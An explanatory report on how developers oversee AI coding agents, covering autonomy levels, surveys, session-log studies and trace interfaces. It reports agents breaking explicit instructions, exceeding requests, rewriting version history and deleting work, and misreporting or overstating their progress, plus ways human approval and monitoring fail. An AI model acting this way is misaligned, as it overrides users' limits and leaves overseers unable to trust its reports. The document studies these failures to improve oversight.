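# Interfaces for human control of AI coding agents: explanations, uncertainty indicators and user-set limits

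## What does a person control when an AI agent writes software?

An AI coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it read files, edit code and run commands over many steps towards a goal. A developer describes the goal in ordinary language, and the agent works on it for minutes or hours and returns a set of changed files. Claude Code, Devin and OpenHands are well-known examples. The developer writes little of the code, so their remaining role is oversight, which covers everything a person does to direct, limit, watch, check and correct the agent's work. Nearly all oversight happens through an interface, which may be a chat panel, a list of the agent's steps, a button to approve or refuse, or a view of the changed lines.

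### From single suggestions to a loop

Programmers had less to oversee with earlier AI tools because they could look at each piece of code before it entered the program. Code completion, which GitHub Copilot made popular, suggests a few lines at the cursor, and the programmer presses a key to accept them or keeps typing. Chat assistants answer questions and propose edits, and the programmer decides what to do with them. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "agent" for a system that can use tools, run commands, observe the feedback and plan further actions. Several products that were assistants when the paper made this distinction in spring 2025 have since gained agents, but the distinction is still useful.

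An agent works in a loop. The surrounding program sends the model the developer's request and a list of tools the model may call, such as "read a file" or "run a command". The model returns text that includes a tool call. The program carries out the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which produces the next call. The run ends when the model returns a message with no tool call, or when someone stops it.

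The model acts only through ordinary software, even to read or edit a file, and that software can record each action, block it, or hold it until a person answers. Most of the controls work at this point. They matter more than they did for code completion because the agent works in a loop, so its thirtieth step builds on a wrong guess made at the third, possibly without anyone having seen the mistake.

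Agent runs can now be long. The newest models can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, according to The Information's account of a November 2026 update from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems (relayed by Faisal, 2026, in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). METR is cautious about such numbers. In the title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which tracks results on an older set of tasks, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

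AI agents can complete some long tasks, but not reliably. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October, agents working alone on the company's internal research succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success rates also varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. A developer who hands over an afternoon's work therefore cannot assume that the result will be correct, and someone has to check it.

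### One task and the records it leaves

Suppose a developer maintains a small web service that stores task lists. Other programs fetch tasks through its API, the set of requests the service accepts. The developer types: "Add a filter so that clients can fetch only the tasks of a given priority."

The agent searches the repository and reads two files. The first contains the handler, the code that receives the web request, and the second is a service file with the code that gets the tasks from the database. The agent writes a short plan, edits the handler to accept a priority value, edits the service file to apply it, adds three tests and runs the test suite. Two steps along the way are less routine. The agent proposes changing a public function, one that other code relies on, from `list_tasks(user, limit)` to `list_tasks(user, priority, limit)`. It also asks to install a package that checks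 whether the priority value is valid.

Either step could do damage, though neither is absurd. For example, a nightly export script in another repository might call `list_tasks(user, 50)` to get a user's first 50 tasks. After the change, 50 would be treated as the priority, and because no task has that priority, the export would be empty. Every test in the agent's repository would still pass. The package may also run its own code during installation, on the developer's machine and with the developer's permissions.

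The run leaves four records. The plan is the model's description of what it is going to do, which may differ from what it does. The action log lists the tool calls and their results, and is written by the surrounding program, not the model. It is the fullest account of what the agent did, but it can have hundreds of entries and doesn't include the agent's reasons. The self-report is the model's closing message. It might be "Added priority filtering; all tests pass", which in this case is true but omits the changed function. The diff shows the lines added, removed or changed, and software computes it from the files themselves.

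Developers rarely see these raw records. The interface instead shows a trace, which is the selection of steps, commentary, reasoning text and results that its designers chose to display. In the version of OpenHands that Chen and colleagues studied, the user talked to the agent in a chat panel and could open side tabs to see an overview of the changes or edit files by hand.

The diff shows exactly how the code changed, but it may show nothing else. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) treats code and actions as two separate things to check, because a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose a password, without changing a line of the finished program. In the example, the diff shows the new function and at most one added line naming the package. Any record of what the package did while it installed is somewhere else, if one exists. The export script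 that is about to break appears in none of the four records because the agent never opened it, so only a person who knows that the script exists can connect it with the changed function.

### Before, during and after the run

The developer can act on this task at three points, the first of which is before the run. She can make the request more specific ("leave public functions alone") or put the same sentence in an instruction file, a text file in the repository that the model reads as guidance but may not follow. She can set an enforced rule, so that the surrounding program blocks package installs even if the model attempts them. Or she can run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files, commands and networks it can reach.

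During the run, the user can correct the plan, answer a question, refuse a package, interrupt, or take over the work. *Position*, a paper by Wang, Yang and colleagues on what coding-agent research neglects, calls the moments that invite such interventions "control points". In its example, a user asks for a portfolio website. The agent asks early on whether the design should be dark or light, and midway it offers a choice of styling tools. At the end, the user says that the home page is good and the "About" page needs work. The paper proposes scoring an agent's steerability by how similar its run after an intervention is to the run that the user's correction called for, averaged over many interventions.

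After the agent finishes, the user can read the diff, try the feature, send the work back or discard it. This is often early enough for code, since version control can restore an edited file in seconds. It is too late to stop code that an installed package has already run, or a command that has already sent data to an outside server. Even careful review of the finished code therefore can't replace earlier limits and approvals.

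### Five roles for the user

How much of this falls to the person depends on how someone designed the agent. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they insist that it is a separate matter from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. A weak one can run unattended on simple, well-defined tasks. They distinguish five levels by the role left to the user, which look like this in the priority-filter task:

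| Role of the user | What happens in the example | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The developer decides what to change and calls on the agent for single edits | All planning; the agent acts only on request |
| Collaborator | The two share a plan; the developer writes the service file while the agent writes the handler and tests | Editing the plan, taking over any step |
| Consultant | The agent leads, and asks whether clients need to filter by several priorities at once | Feedback, pauses and requests for changes, perhaps with no way to take over |
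| Approver | The agent settles that question itself and stops only for the package | Yes or no on specified actions; supplying passwords or keys |
| Observer | The agent installs the package, changes the function and finishes | Reading the log; an emergency off-switch |

The difference between a consultant and an approver is easy to underrate because both get messages from the agent. The agent asks a consultant open questions while the answers can still shape the design, but it asks an approver only to confirm a finished choice. Feng and colleagues worry about the approver in particular. A disengaged user may rubber-stamp requests, and an agent told to seek approval before consequential actions may not reliably recognise them. The signature change illustrates the second problem, since the agent may treat it as just another edit.

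*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses the five roles to sort an organisation's own agents by risk, traces them to an older ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment. The roles are harder to apply to everyday work. When Wu and colleagues piloted a survey question based on them, developers found the options slow and difficult to interpret, and the team switched to a plain five-point scale from close supervision to independent work. The pilot had only three participants, so this is weak evidence. Wang and colleagues object to treating autonomy as one global setting, because users want to hand over broad goals at some moments and make precise local changes at others. The roles seem to describe single decisions better than whole products, since the same developer might well be an observer for edits to test files,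 an approver for package installs and a consultant on the shape of the API, all within one run.

### What counts as effective oversight

A role gives a person the opportunity to catch an agent's mistakes, but whether she catches them has to be tested. The obvious measure is the share of the agent's errors that she stops. Studies should also measure the share of good work she wrongly rejects, the time she spends, her mental load, and how well her confidence matches the facts. Researchers usually assess mental load with a questionnaire straight after the task, so it measures felt effort.

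The first two should be considered together, as a hypothetical example illustrates. An agent requests 100 actions, of which 95 are fine and 5 are harmful, and three developers judge them.

| Developer | Harmful actions stopped | Good actions refused | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 5 | 0 of 95 | 95% |
| Refuses everything | 5 of 5 | 95 of 95 | 5% |
| Reads each request | 4 of 5 | 5 of 95 | 94% |

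The developer who approves everything is right 95% of the time but contributes nothing. Feng and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that needs only a simple approval to proceed is about as risky as one that never asks. The developer who refuses everything blocks every harmful action but does not separate harmful actions from harmless ones. Neither developer's answers depend on what the agent proposes to do. The third developer's answers do, yet her overall accuracy is one percentage point lower than that of the developer who approves everything.

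Wang and colleagues define verifiability as V = E[A(s, y)], the expected agreement between a person's verdict on the agent's output, s, and the true verdict, y. A is a measure of agreement, and they suggest accuracy as an example. The definition is sound, but when most of an agent's work is good, a developer can score high on accuracy by approving everything. A study that reports only accuracy could therefore rank the first developer above the third. Reporting the two error rates separately avoids this.

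Whether reading the requests is worthwhile depends on how much time it takes and saves. Suppose each request takes a minute to read and each wrongful refusal takes five minutes to sort out. The third developer spends 100 minutes reading and 25 on needless refusals, and she stops four harmful actions that the first developer lets through. She saves time overall if each of those actions would have wasted more than about 31 minutes on average. An empty nightly export that nobody notices for a week would waste far more time than that, while a clumsy variable name would waste less. This calculation depends on her reading the hundredth request as attentively as the first, which is doubtful, since attention tends to decline as approval requests repeat.

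Overreliance is accepting an AI's output or action when it is wrong. The third developer approves 91 of the 100 actions but over-relies only once, while the first approves all 100 and over-relies five times. A high approval rate in a product's usage data is therefore weak evidence of overreliance without knowing how many of the approved actions were bad.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the statement is right. If a developer says "90% sure" about each of fifty diffs, about forty-five of them should turn out correct. The term also applies to the confidence figures an agent attaches to its own work. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. Good calibration doesn't guarantee good oversight. The developer who approves everything could say "95% sure" for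 each of the hundred actions and be perfectly calibrated while stopping none of the harmful ones. Her confidence helps her catch harmful actions only if it is lower for those actions than for the others.

All of these measures except time and mental load require somebody to know which actions were wrong. In an experiment, researchers can plant the errors themselves or choose tasks with known answers, though this makes the tasks tidier than real work. Records from everyday use contain thousands of real approvals, but they usually don't show whether the developer should have given them.

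## How do developers supervise coding agents now?

Researchers have written much less about how people oversee AI in practice than about how they should. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee agents. Sixteen used agents at least several times a week. The researchers worked at Microsoft, and so did twelve of the developers, because developers at other firms were reluctant to discuss confidential projects.

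Dhanorkar and colleagues sort the oversight that developers described in interviews into four forms: control set beforehand, joint planning, live monitoring and later review. The interviewer asked separately about the time before, during and after a run, so these categories partly reflect the questions. They are still useful because they make it easy to see that these developers did hardly any live monitoring.

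### Limits and plans before the run

Developers can control an agent in advance through settings and standing instructions. One developer kept an enforced deny list of things the agent must never delete. Another constantly revised the instruction file in his repository, which he called his most important asset. Others never changed the defaults. Most participants relied on their prompts, and several felt they had little control over what the agent then did.

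In joint planning, the developer and the agent draft a plan, debate its structure and divide the task into pieces small enough to test separately. When the agent kept misunderstanding what was needed, one developer wrote the core of the code himself and gave it to the agent as a starting point. In the priority-filter task, the developer and the agent could agree before any edit that `list_tasks` will keep its current arguments. It is hard to know how much to specify, because developers rarely think to write down what seems obvious to them, and the agent may guess wrongly about what they leave out.

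Developers also plan when researchers watch them work. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) observed 13 developers with at least three years' professional experience working on tasks of their own choosing. Two were only debugging, and each of the other 11 wrote a plan themselves, revised one the agent had drafted, or had the agent polish one they had written.

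Dividing the work may help too. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 Microsoft developers work on 33 open issues with the agent in Cursor, a code editor. Developers who handed over one piece at a time succeeded more often than those who handed over the whole issue at once. But the developers chose their own approach, so differences between the issues or the developers could explain some of the gap.

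How much freedom the agent gets after that depends partly on the developer. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 and asked them to rate how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, using the five-point scale. For testing, 53% chose one of the two most independent levels, compared with 34% for planning, but ratings for every activity covered the whole scale. In a statistical model, developers' general tendencies accounted for 27.6% of the variance in ratings, while average differences between activities accounted for only 2.1%.

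Neither predicts it very well. The remaining 70.3% of the variance includes measurement error and differences in how each developer treats particular activities. A developer who gives the agent more autonomy on tests than on the API would add to that remainder, so the result doesn't mean that people pick one level of autonomy and apply it to everything.

The survey has limits that apply to all its findings below. Wu and colleagues recruited 124 respondents through social media and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and 79 through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. This is a convenience sample of people who currently use agents, so it leaves out anyone who tried them and gave up. The team also discarded about two-thirds of the submissions, 251 of them because the respondent had finished suspiciously fast. The main results pointed the same way in both groups, which is reassuring,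 but all the answers are self-reported, including those about how carefully people review.

### Watching and stepping in

Most of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning while it worked, though a few glanced at the log. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. The researchers suspect this is because the tasks were small. On production code, participants usually delegated work that the agent could finish in a "few dozen seconds to a minute", as one put it, so it was easier to wait and look at the result.

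Usage data from Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, fit that explanation. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn, from when the agent starts working until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. But the longest turns were growing, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. A habit of not watching the agent does little harm when a turn lasts 45 seconds, but it could do a good deal when one lasts 45 minutes.

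Kumar and colleagues saw nearly the opposite. Their participants followed the agent live after 84% of prompts, even though Cursor let them do other work in the meantime. For 23% of prompts, watching was the only check they made. They stopped the agent early for just 11%. Most participants were new to Cursor, and they were thinking aloud in front of a researcher, which probably made them less likely to turn to other work. The study also used an early-2025 version of the tool. In Wu and colleagues' later survey, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, but "watched" could cover anything from close reading to an occasional glance.

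Developers usually step in because the agent is doing the wrong job. In the survey, 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 54% because its approach was wrong or overcomplicated, and 51% because it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. Stepping in doesn't always work. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees found that a redirected agent never quite got back on track, so he stopped it, rewrote the prompt and started again.

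Developers want the agent to stop by itself at some of these moments. Of Wu and colleagues' respondents, 65% wanted it to consult them before it changed critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when their instructions were unclear. People tended to ask for check-ins where they had run into trouble, although there was no such link for risky commands. Among those who intervened because the agent took too much time or money, 63% wanted a check-in when it used more than expected, compared with 20% of the others.

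Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. These frequencies don't show whether it asked at the right moments.

### What developers end up correcting

Session logs avoid the problem of faulty memory. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public repositories. They looked for misalignment, defined as a breakdown between developer and agent that shows when the developer corrects the agent or objects. A language model picked out candidate episodes, and a second pass discarded nearly half of them, leaving 16,118. Two people checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% genuine.

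The episodes take seven forms. The table separates sessions in a code editor from sessions on the command line, where developers type instructions into a terminal. One episode can take more than one form, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| What the agent did | All episodes | Code editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction or limit | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
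| Misreported the state of its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Ran a malformed command or tool call | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

Faulty code ranks only fourth. In one episode where the agent broke an explicit limit, a developer asked for a minimal database change to allow empty values in one column, and the agent produced a full migration workflow. In another, where the agent misread the developer's intent, the developer asked for pagination and got infinite scrolling instead of numbered pages. The survey and the logs have different weaknesses, but both suggest that developers spend much of their corrective effort getting the agent to do what they asked.

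In 90.5% of the episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to undo, such as rewriting a project's version history and deleting unsaved work. Tang and colleagues warn that this does not prove the agents are safe, since developers were there to catch problems before they spread.

Among the 9.3% of the study's episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91.5% and corrected itself in 3.0%. An episode only counts if the developer objected or made a correction, so a mistake that the agent fixed first would usually not appear in the data. The high share for developer pushback therefore largely results from this definition and doesn't show that agents almost never notice their own mistakes.

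Errors that nobody noticed are missing for the same reason, and those matter most for judging oversight. This makes it hard to interpret the difference between command-line sessions, which had 0.051 episodes per user turn, and code editors, which had 0.132. Agents on the command line may make fewer mistakes, or their users may see less of the work and so object less often. The agents and tasks also differed. When an episode caused damage, it reached systems outside the project in 7.8% of command-line cases and 1.6% of editor cases, which is some reason for concern about the less closely watched setting.

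The rate of episodes per turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while broken instructions and false progress reports made up a growing share of episodes. Because the overall rate fell, this growing share doesn't show that either problem became more common.

### Four shortcuts in reviewing the work

Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees talked about later review more than any other form of oversight. Some were very thorough, including one who said he read and approved every line of serious software. Huang and colleagues observed that nine developers working within their expertise also reviewed each change the agent made. Developers also prefer the code to the agent's description of it. After responses that changed code, Kumar and colleagues' participants looked at the diff 67% of the time and at the explanation 31% of the time.

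In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-written code. Asking the agent for a fix can mean rereading everything, because the agent may have changed something else too. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four shortcuts that developers use to cope with the volume.

Some developers review the agent's plan instead of its work. One interviewee looked at the plan, objected if he disliked something, and said he didn't care what the agent did in between. This saves a lot of reading if the agent keeps to the plan and the plan covers everything important. The agent may not keep to it, since broken instructions were the most common complaint in Tang and colleagues' logs. The plan may also leave out something important. A plan for the priority filter might say "update the service file to filter by priority", and the agent could follow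 it exactly while changing `list_tasks` and breaking the nightly export.

Others rely on passing tests. One developer pointed out that a test result is much quicker to read than the code. Another imagined treating the entire source folder as a black box, as long as people took full responsibility for the tests. But if the agent writes the tests as well as the code, it can build the same misunderstanding into both, and Dhanorkar and colleagues cite earlier research that found patches which passed their tests but did not work. Tests also can't reveal problems in programs they don't cover, such as the export script in another repository. Relying on tests may be less common than the interviews suggest, as only 38% of Wu and colleagues' respondents reported doing so when reviewing agent-written code, while 56% inspected diffs.

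Skimming can work well when developers know what they are looking for. One interviewee looked over every method signature, the line that gives a function's name and arguments, before he sent code onward. This check would catch the change to `list_tasks`. He also checked that the agent's closing summary matched its earlier reasoning. That check is much weaker, because the model wrote both and they can agree while the code is wrong. Developers who skim are most likely to miss errors that look right and parts that are missing. In the survey, 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 41% said that agents often claimed to be finished when parts were missing or broken.

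The riskiest shortcut is probably trusting the agent in an area the developer doesn't know well, because the developer is least likely to notice a failure there. One interviewee released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He reviewed every line, and "they looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is some evidence of correctness, but two agents can misread an ambiguous prompt in the same way.

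Huang and colleagues observed three developers who monitored the agent on unfamiliar tasks instead of simply trusting it. They did not necessarily read the code, but they closely watched the agent's decisions and the program's behavior when it ran. Two refused packages that the agent proposed installing, and one used a debugger to track down faulty code. A developer can do all of this without being fluent in the programming language.

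Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair, since nobody can read everything. But the interviews don't show how often each shortcut let a serious error through, so we can't tell from them which ones are good enough.

### Careful about code, less careful about actions

Reviewing the diff does not cover agent actions such as installing a package or reading a password file. Wu and colleagues asked about seven types of action, and 64% of respondents said they often approved at least one type without close review. Among the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%, compared with 67% among the rest. Developers who review code carefully do not seem to review actions more carefully, although a sample of this size can't rule out a moderate difference.

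These numbers may be less worrying than they seem. The 61% includes anyone who approves at least one type of action without a close look, and some actions don't need one. For example, approving web access without much thought is reasonable if the agent only ever opens the same documentation site. The least common answer was also the most worrying, with 21% often approving access to secrets or other sensitive files without a close look.

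Scrutiny was lowest where it seemed most needed. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards to compensate. The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems reported less careful approval than the others for six of the seven action types. Inspecting diffs and reviewing actions were not entirely separate, since people who inspected diffs were more careful about several types of action, including destructive commands.

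Respondents who knew about the risks were not more cautious either. Of the 147 who were aware of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This result casts doubt on the hope that awareness alone will make people read approval requests. It does not show that learning about incidents makes developers careless, because the survey took place at one point in time and respondents who tend to tick many boxes would produce some of the same pattern.

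Anthropic's data on Claude Code record what users did, not what they remember doing. Users with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose over the same range, from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving each step and intervene when something goes wrong.

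That is plausible, but the rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance than it looks. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it. Once she switches to automatic approval, she can stop the agent mid-run only by interrupting it, so she might interrupt more often even if she pays less attention. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with catching errors. When Anthropic had Claude classify them, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and found the agent slow, stuck or excessive in 17%. Without knowing which actions were harmful, we can't say whether experienced users catch more of them.

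Supervision also becomes less common as tasks get harder. In Anthropic's data from other companies' agents that run on its models, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks showed some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic again used Claude to make these classifications, which miss any checks made outside the record.

Some of these habits will soon be harder to study. Claude Code used to ask for approval of each action unless the user changed the setting. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approved 97% of the requests, most of which were probably for safe, routine commands. The company has now made a mode without this manual review the default on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. A session without manual approvals is therefore no longer evidence that the user chose to trust the agent, since she may never have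 opened the settings.

### A lighter workload that is still tiring

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% of developers said agents had reduced their workload. Yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, and half of all respondents were in both groups. The most demanding activities were understanding code they had not written, keeping track of changes across files and sessions, and dealing with uncertainty about whether the result was correct. Agents seem to shift much of the developer's work from writing code to judging it.

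Tired supervisors may review code less carefully. Half of the respondents said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who found it demanding to monitor agents alongside other work, or to handle approval requests and interruptions, were somewhat more likely to say so. The correlations were weak (about 0.23 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match), and the survey can't show whether the strain or the approvals came first.

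Wu and colleagues also asked what would make developers willing to give agents more autonomy. Of the 175 developers who gave usable answers, 66% asked for more reliable work, 35% wanted to see what the agent was doing and why, 34% wanted firm limits on what it could do, and 19% wanted to be able to contain or undo its mistakes. One developer asked for "a persistent, reviewable action log". Only 20% of the respondents currently log or audit what their agents do.

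## Does a display of the agent's steps help people find its errors?

About a third of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they would give agents more autonomy if they could see what the agent was doing and why. Most coding agents already show a trace as they work, but it is too long to read. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which coding agents produced 34 to 47 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, while an average adult reads about 5. A summary is quicker to read but may leave out the step that went wrong. In the priority-filter task, "updated the service file" would accurately summarize the edit without showing that it breaks the nightly export.

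### What people missed in a full trace

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) report three studies of this problem, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm who had used agents before. The agent mostly browsed the web, so the results apply to code only by analogy. Its interface, Magentic-UI, shows the plan, a line of text for every action, a summary of each group of actions, a live view of the browser and a series of screenshots. The user can edit the plan, take over the browser and approve or refuse consequential actions.

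In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. The agent had to put a pizza in a shopping cart, list all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of the 31 finished attempts, 16 gave a wrong result, even though the researchers marked generously. The aquarium task went worst, with 10 wrong answers out of 12. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of the three reached the right answer.

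Most of these mistakes were visible somewhere in the trace, but many participants looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the trace only if the answer seemed odd. A total based on a guessed ticket price doesn't seem odd, so it gave them no reason to check. Some chose not to check even when they had a reason to. One noticed that the agent was using an unofficial website and decided to trust it. Others found the text and screenshots so repetitive that it was hard to catch up after looking away. In the pizza task, the text itself was wrong. One participant read that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the browser showed two, and reading the text more carefully would not have helped.

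### Three ways to shorten the trace

For the second study, the team made three summaries by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. A "citation" summary justified the answer in a short paragraph, with links to the supporting screenshots. A "specification" listed what had to be true for the answer to be right, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. It then listed the assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family wanted no guest passes, and mostly left out the order of events. The full trace was available beside each summary.

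Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether finished answers were correct.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged properly | Correct answers judged properly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The study provides only weak evidence for this ranking. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 judgements out of 23, so the best and worst summaries differ by six judgements. Each summary was also tested on a different set of three tasks, and the specification may have had the easier ones. Participants took longest with the specification and went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. Some of the specification's advantage may therefore come from participants rereading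 the trace.

When participants explained why they had accepted a wrong answer, their most common reason was that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the agent's steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct."

A reasonable sequence of steps is weak evidence that an agent got everything right, because many errors happen inside a step and leave the sequence unchanged. In the aquarium task, a sensible agent looks up the prices, multiplies by four visits and finds the difference between the result and the price of the passes. An agent that invents the youth price follows the same steps, so a flowchart would show the same box for looking up prices. A strange sequence of steps, however, is good evidence that something is wrong.

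The same thing would happen with the priority filter. The agent searched the repository, read two files, edited both, wrote tests and ran them. Any competent developer might have taken these steps, so she would have no reason to stop at the fourth box of the flowchart.

The list of assumptions addresses this more directly. Participants praised it, and two used it to find errors. They also liked that the specification showed what the agent had looked for and failed to find, which the other summaries left out. For the priority filter, the most useful line to display would be "assumes that no code outside this repository calls `list_tasks`". A person or a program would first have to recognise that as an assumption, and in this study the researchers identified the assumptions by hand.

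People's sense of what helps them is also unreliable. Eight of the 12 participants ranked the displays by how well they supported checking, and put the original Magentic-UI trace first because of its detail. It came last when all 12 ranked the displays by preference.

### A quicker check that caught no more errors

The final interface combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement now had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent had found nothing about it, or a red cross if the agent had found something that contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption scrolled the trace to the relevant text and screenshot and highlighted the evidence.

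Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with this interface and four with a copy of the original. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the results as effect sizes, using Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a correction for small samples. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

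When participants correctly spotted a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the old one (*g* = -0.65). The 95% confidence interval for *g* runs from -1.54 to 0.12, so the data are compatible with no gain. Across all answers, the new interface saved only 12 seconds on average (*g* = -0.29).

Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% (*g* = 0.18), or two more correct judgements out of 48. Even this small improvement had nothing to do with finding errors. The paper gives percentages and averages, and only one set of counts fits them:

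| Judgement | Original: number | Original: average confidence (1–7) | New: number | New: average confidence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, rejected | 13 | 3.5 | 13 | 4.2 |
| Wrong answer, accepted | 11 | 3.6 | 11 | 4.8 |
| Correct answer, accepted | 22 | 5.0 | 24 | 4.7 |
| Correct answer, rejected | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | – |

People caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. Both extra correct judgements came from right answers that people no longer rejected.

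The confidence figures are more troubling. With the original interface, people who accepted a wrong answer were clearly less sure than people who accepted a correct one (3.6 against 5.0). With the new interface, the two groups were about equally sure, so people's confidence no longer indicated whether the answer they had accepted was correct. The rise from 3.6 to 4.8 among those who accepted a wrong answer is a large effect (*g* = 0.85), but with 11 judgements for each interface, the interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88, and a larger study might find a much smaller effect.

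The green ticks are a plausible cause, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect them too. The researchers based the ticks on the agent's own account of its work, so participants saw a green tick even if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. The interface made it quicker to check the answer against the agent's account, which doesn't help if the account is false. The checklist also changed what people based their trust on. One participant accepted the answer because the steps, requirements and assumptions each made sense.

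The study could have hidden a real benefit because many participants did the task again themselves in the browser, which would reduce any difference between the two interfaces. Several said they wouldn't do this in ordinary life, so a good display might matter more there. But the researchers wrote every requirement, assumption and highlight by hand. A product would need a model to write them, and it would sometimes get them wrong.

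### Displays built for code

A coding agent's run should be easier to display than a web search, because its actions come in a few types, such as reading, searching, writing and running commands, and the surrounding program records each of them. For *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of coding agents, who distrusted summaries written by the agent and wanted to see evidence of its actions. They then used records of this kind to build VibeTrace, an add-on for the coding agent OpenCode.

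VibeTrace gives each request its own tab, which holds a series of cards, one for each subtask or helper agent. Each card contains a graph that runs from the user's request to the outcome. Every action in between is a node with an icon for its type. Larger nodes took longer, more opaque ones used more tokens, and red ones failed. Clicking a node jumps to the matching place in the conversation, and hovering over it shows the command and its output. The user can also start a new branch from any node with a correction. The earlier work stays in place, and the abandoned branch remains visible.

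To test the VibeTrace display, Yan and colleagues took ten excerpts from real coding sessions and wrote a multiple-choice question about each, on what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. Twenty people with experience of coding agents answered five questions using VibeTrace and five using OpenCode's ordinary terminal output. They got 95% right with VibeTrace and 76% with the terminal, and took 44 seconds per question with VibeTrace instead of 100.

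These large differences are fairly convincing evidence that people can look things up faster in a linked graph than in a long block of text. Finding an error that nobody has pointed out is a different task, because a person answering "where did this run go wrong?" already knows that it went wrong. VibeTrace also marks failed actions in red, which helps a lot if the failure was a crashed command. In the priority-filter run, however, the edit to `list_tasks` succeeded, so it would appear as an ordinary node for writing a file even though the nightly export would still break.

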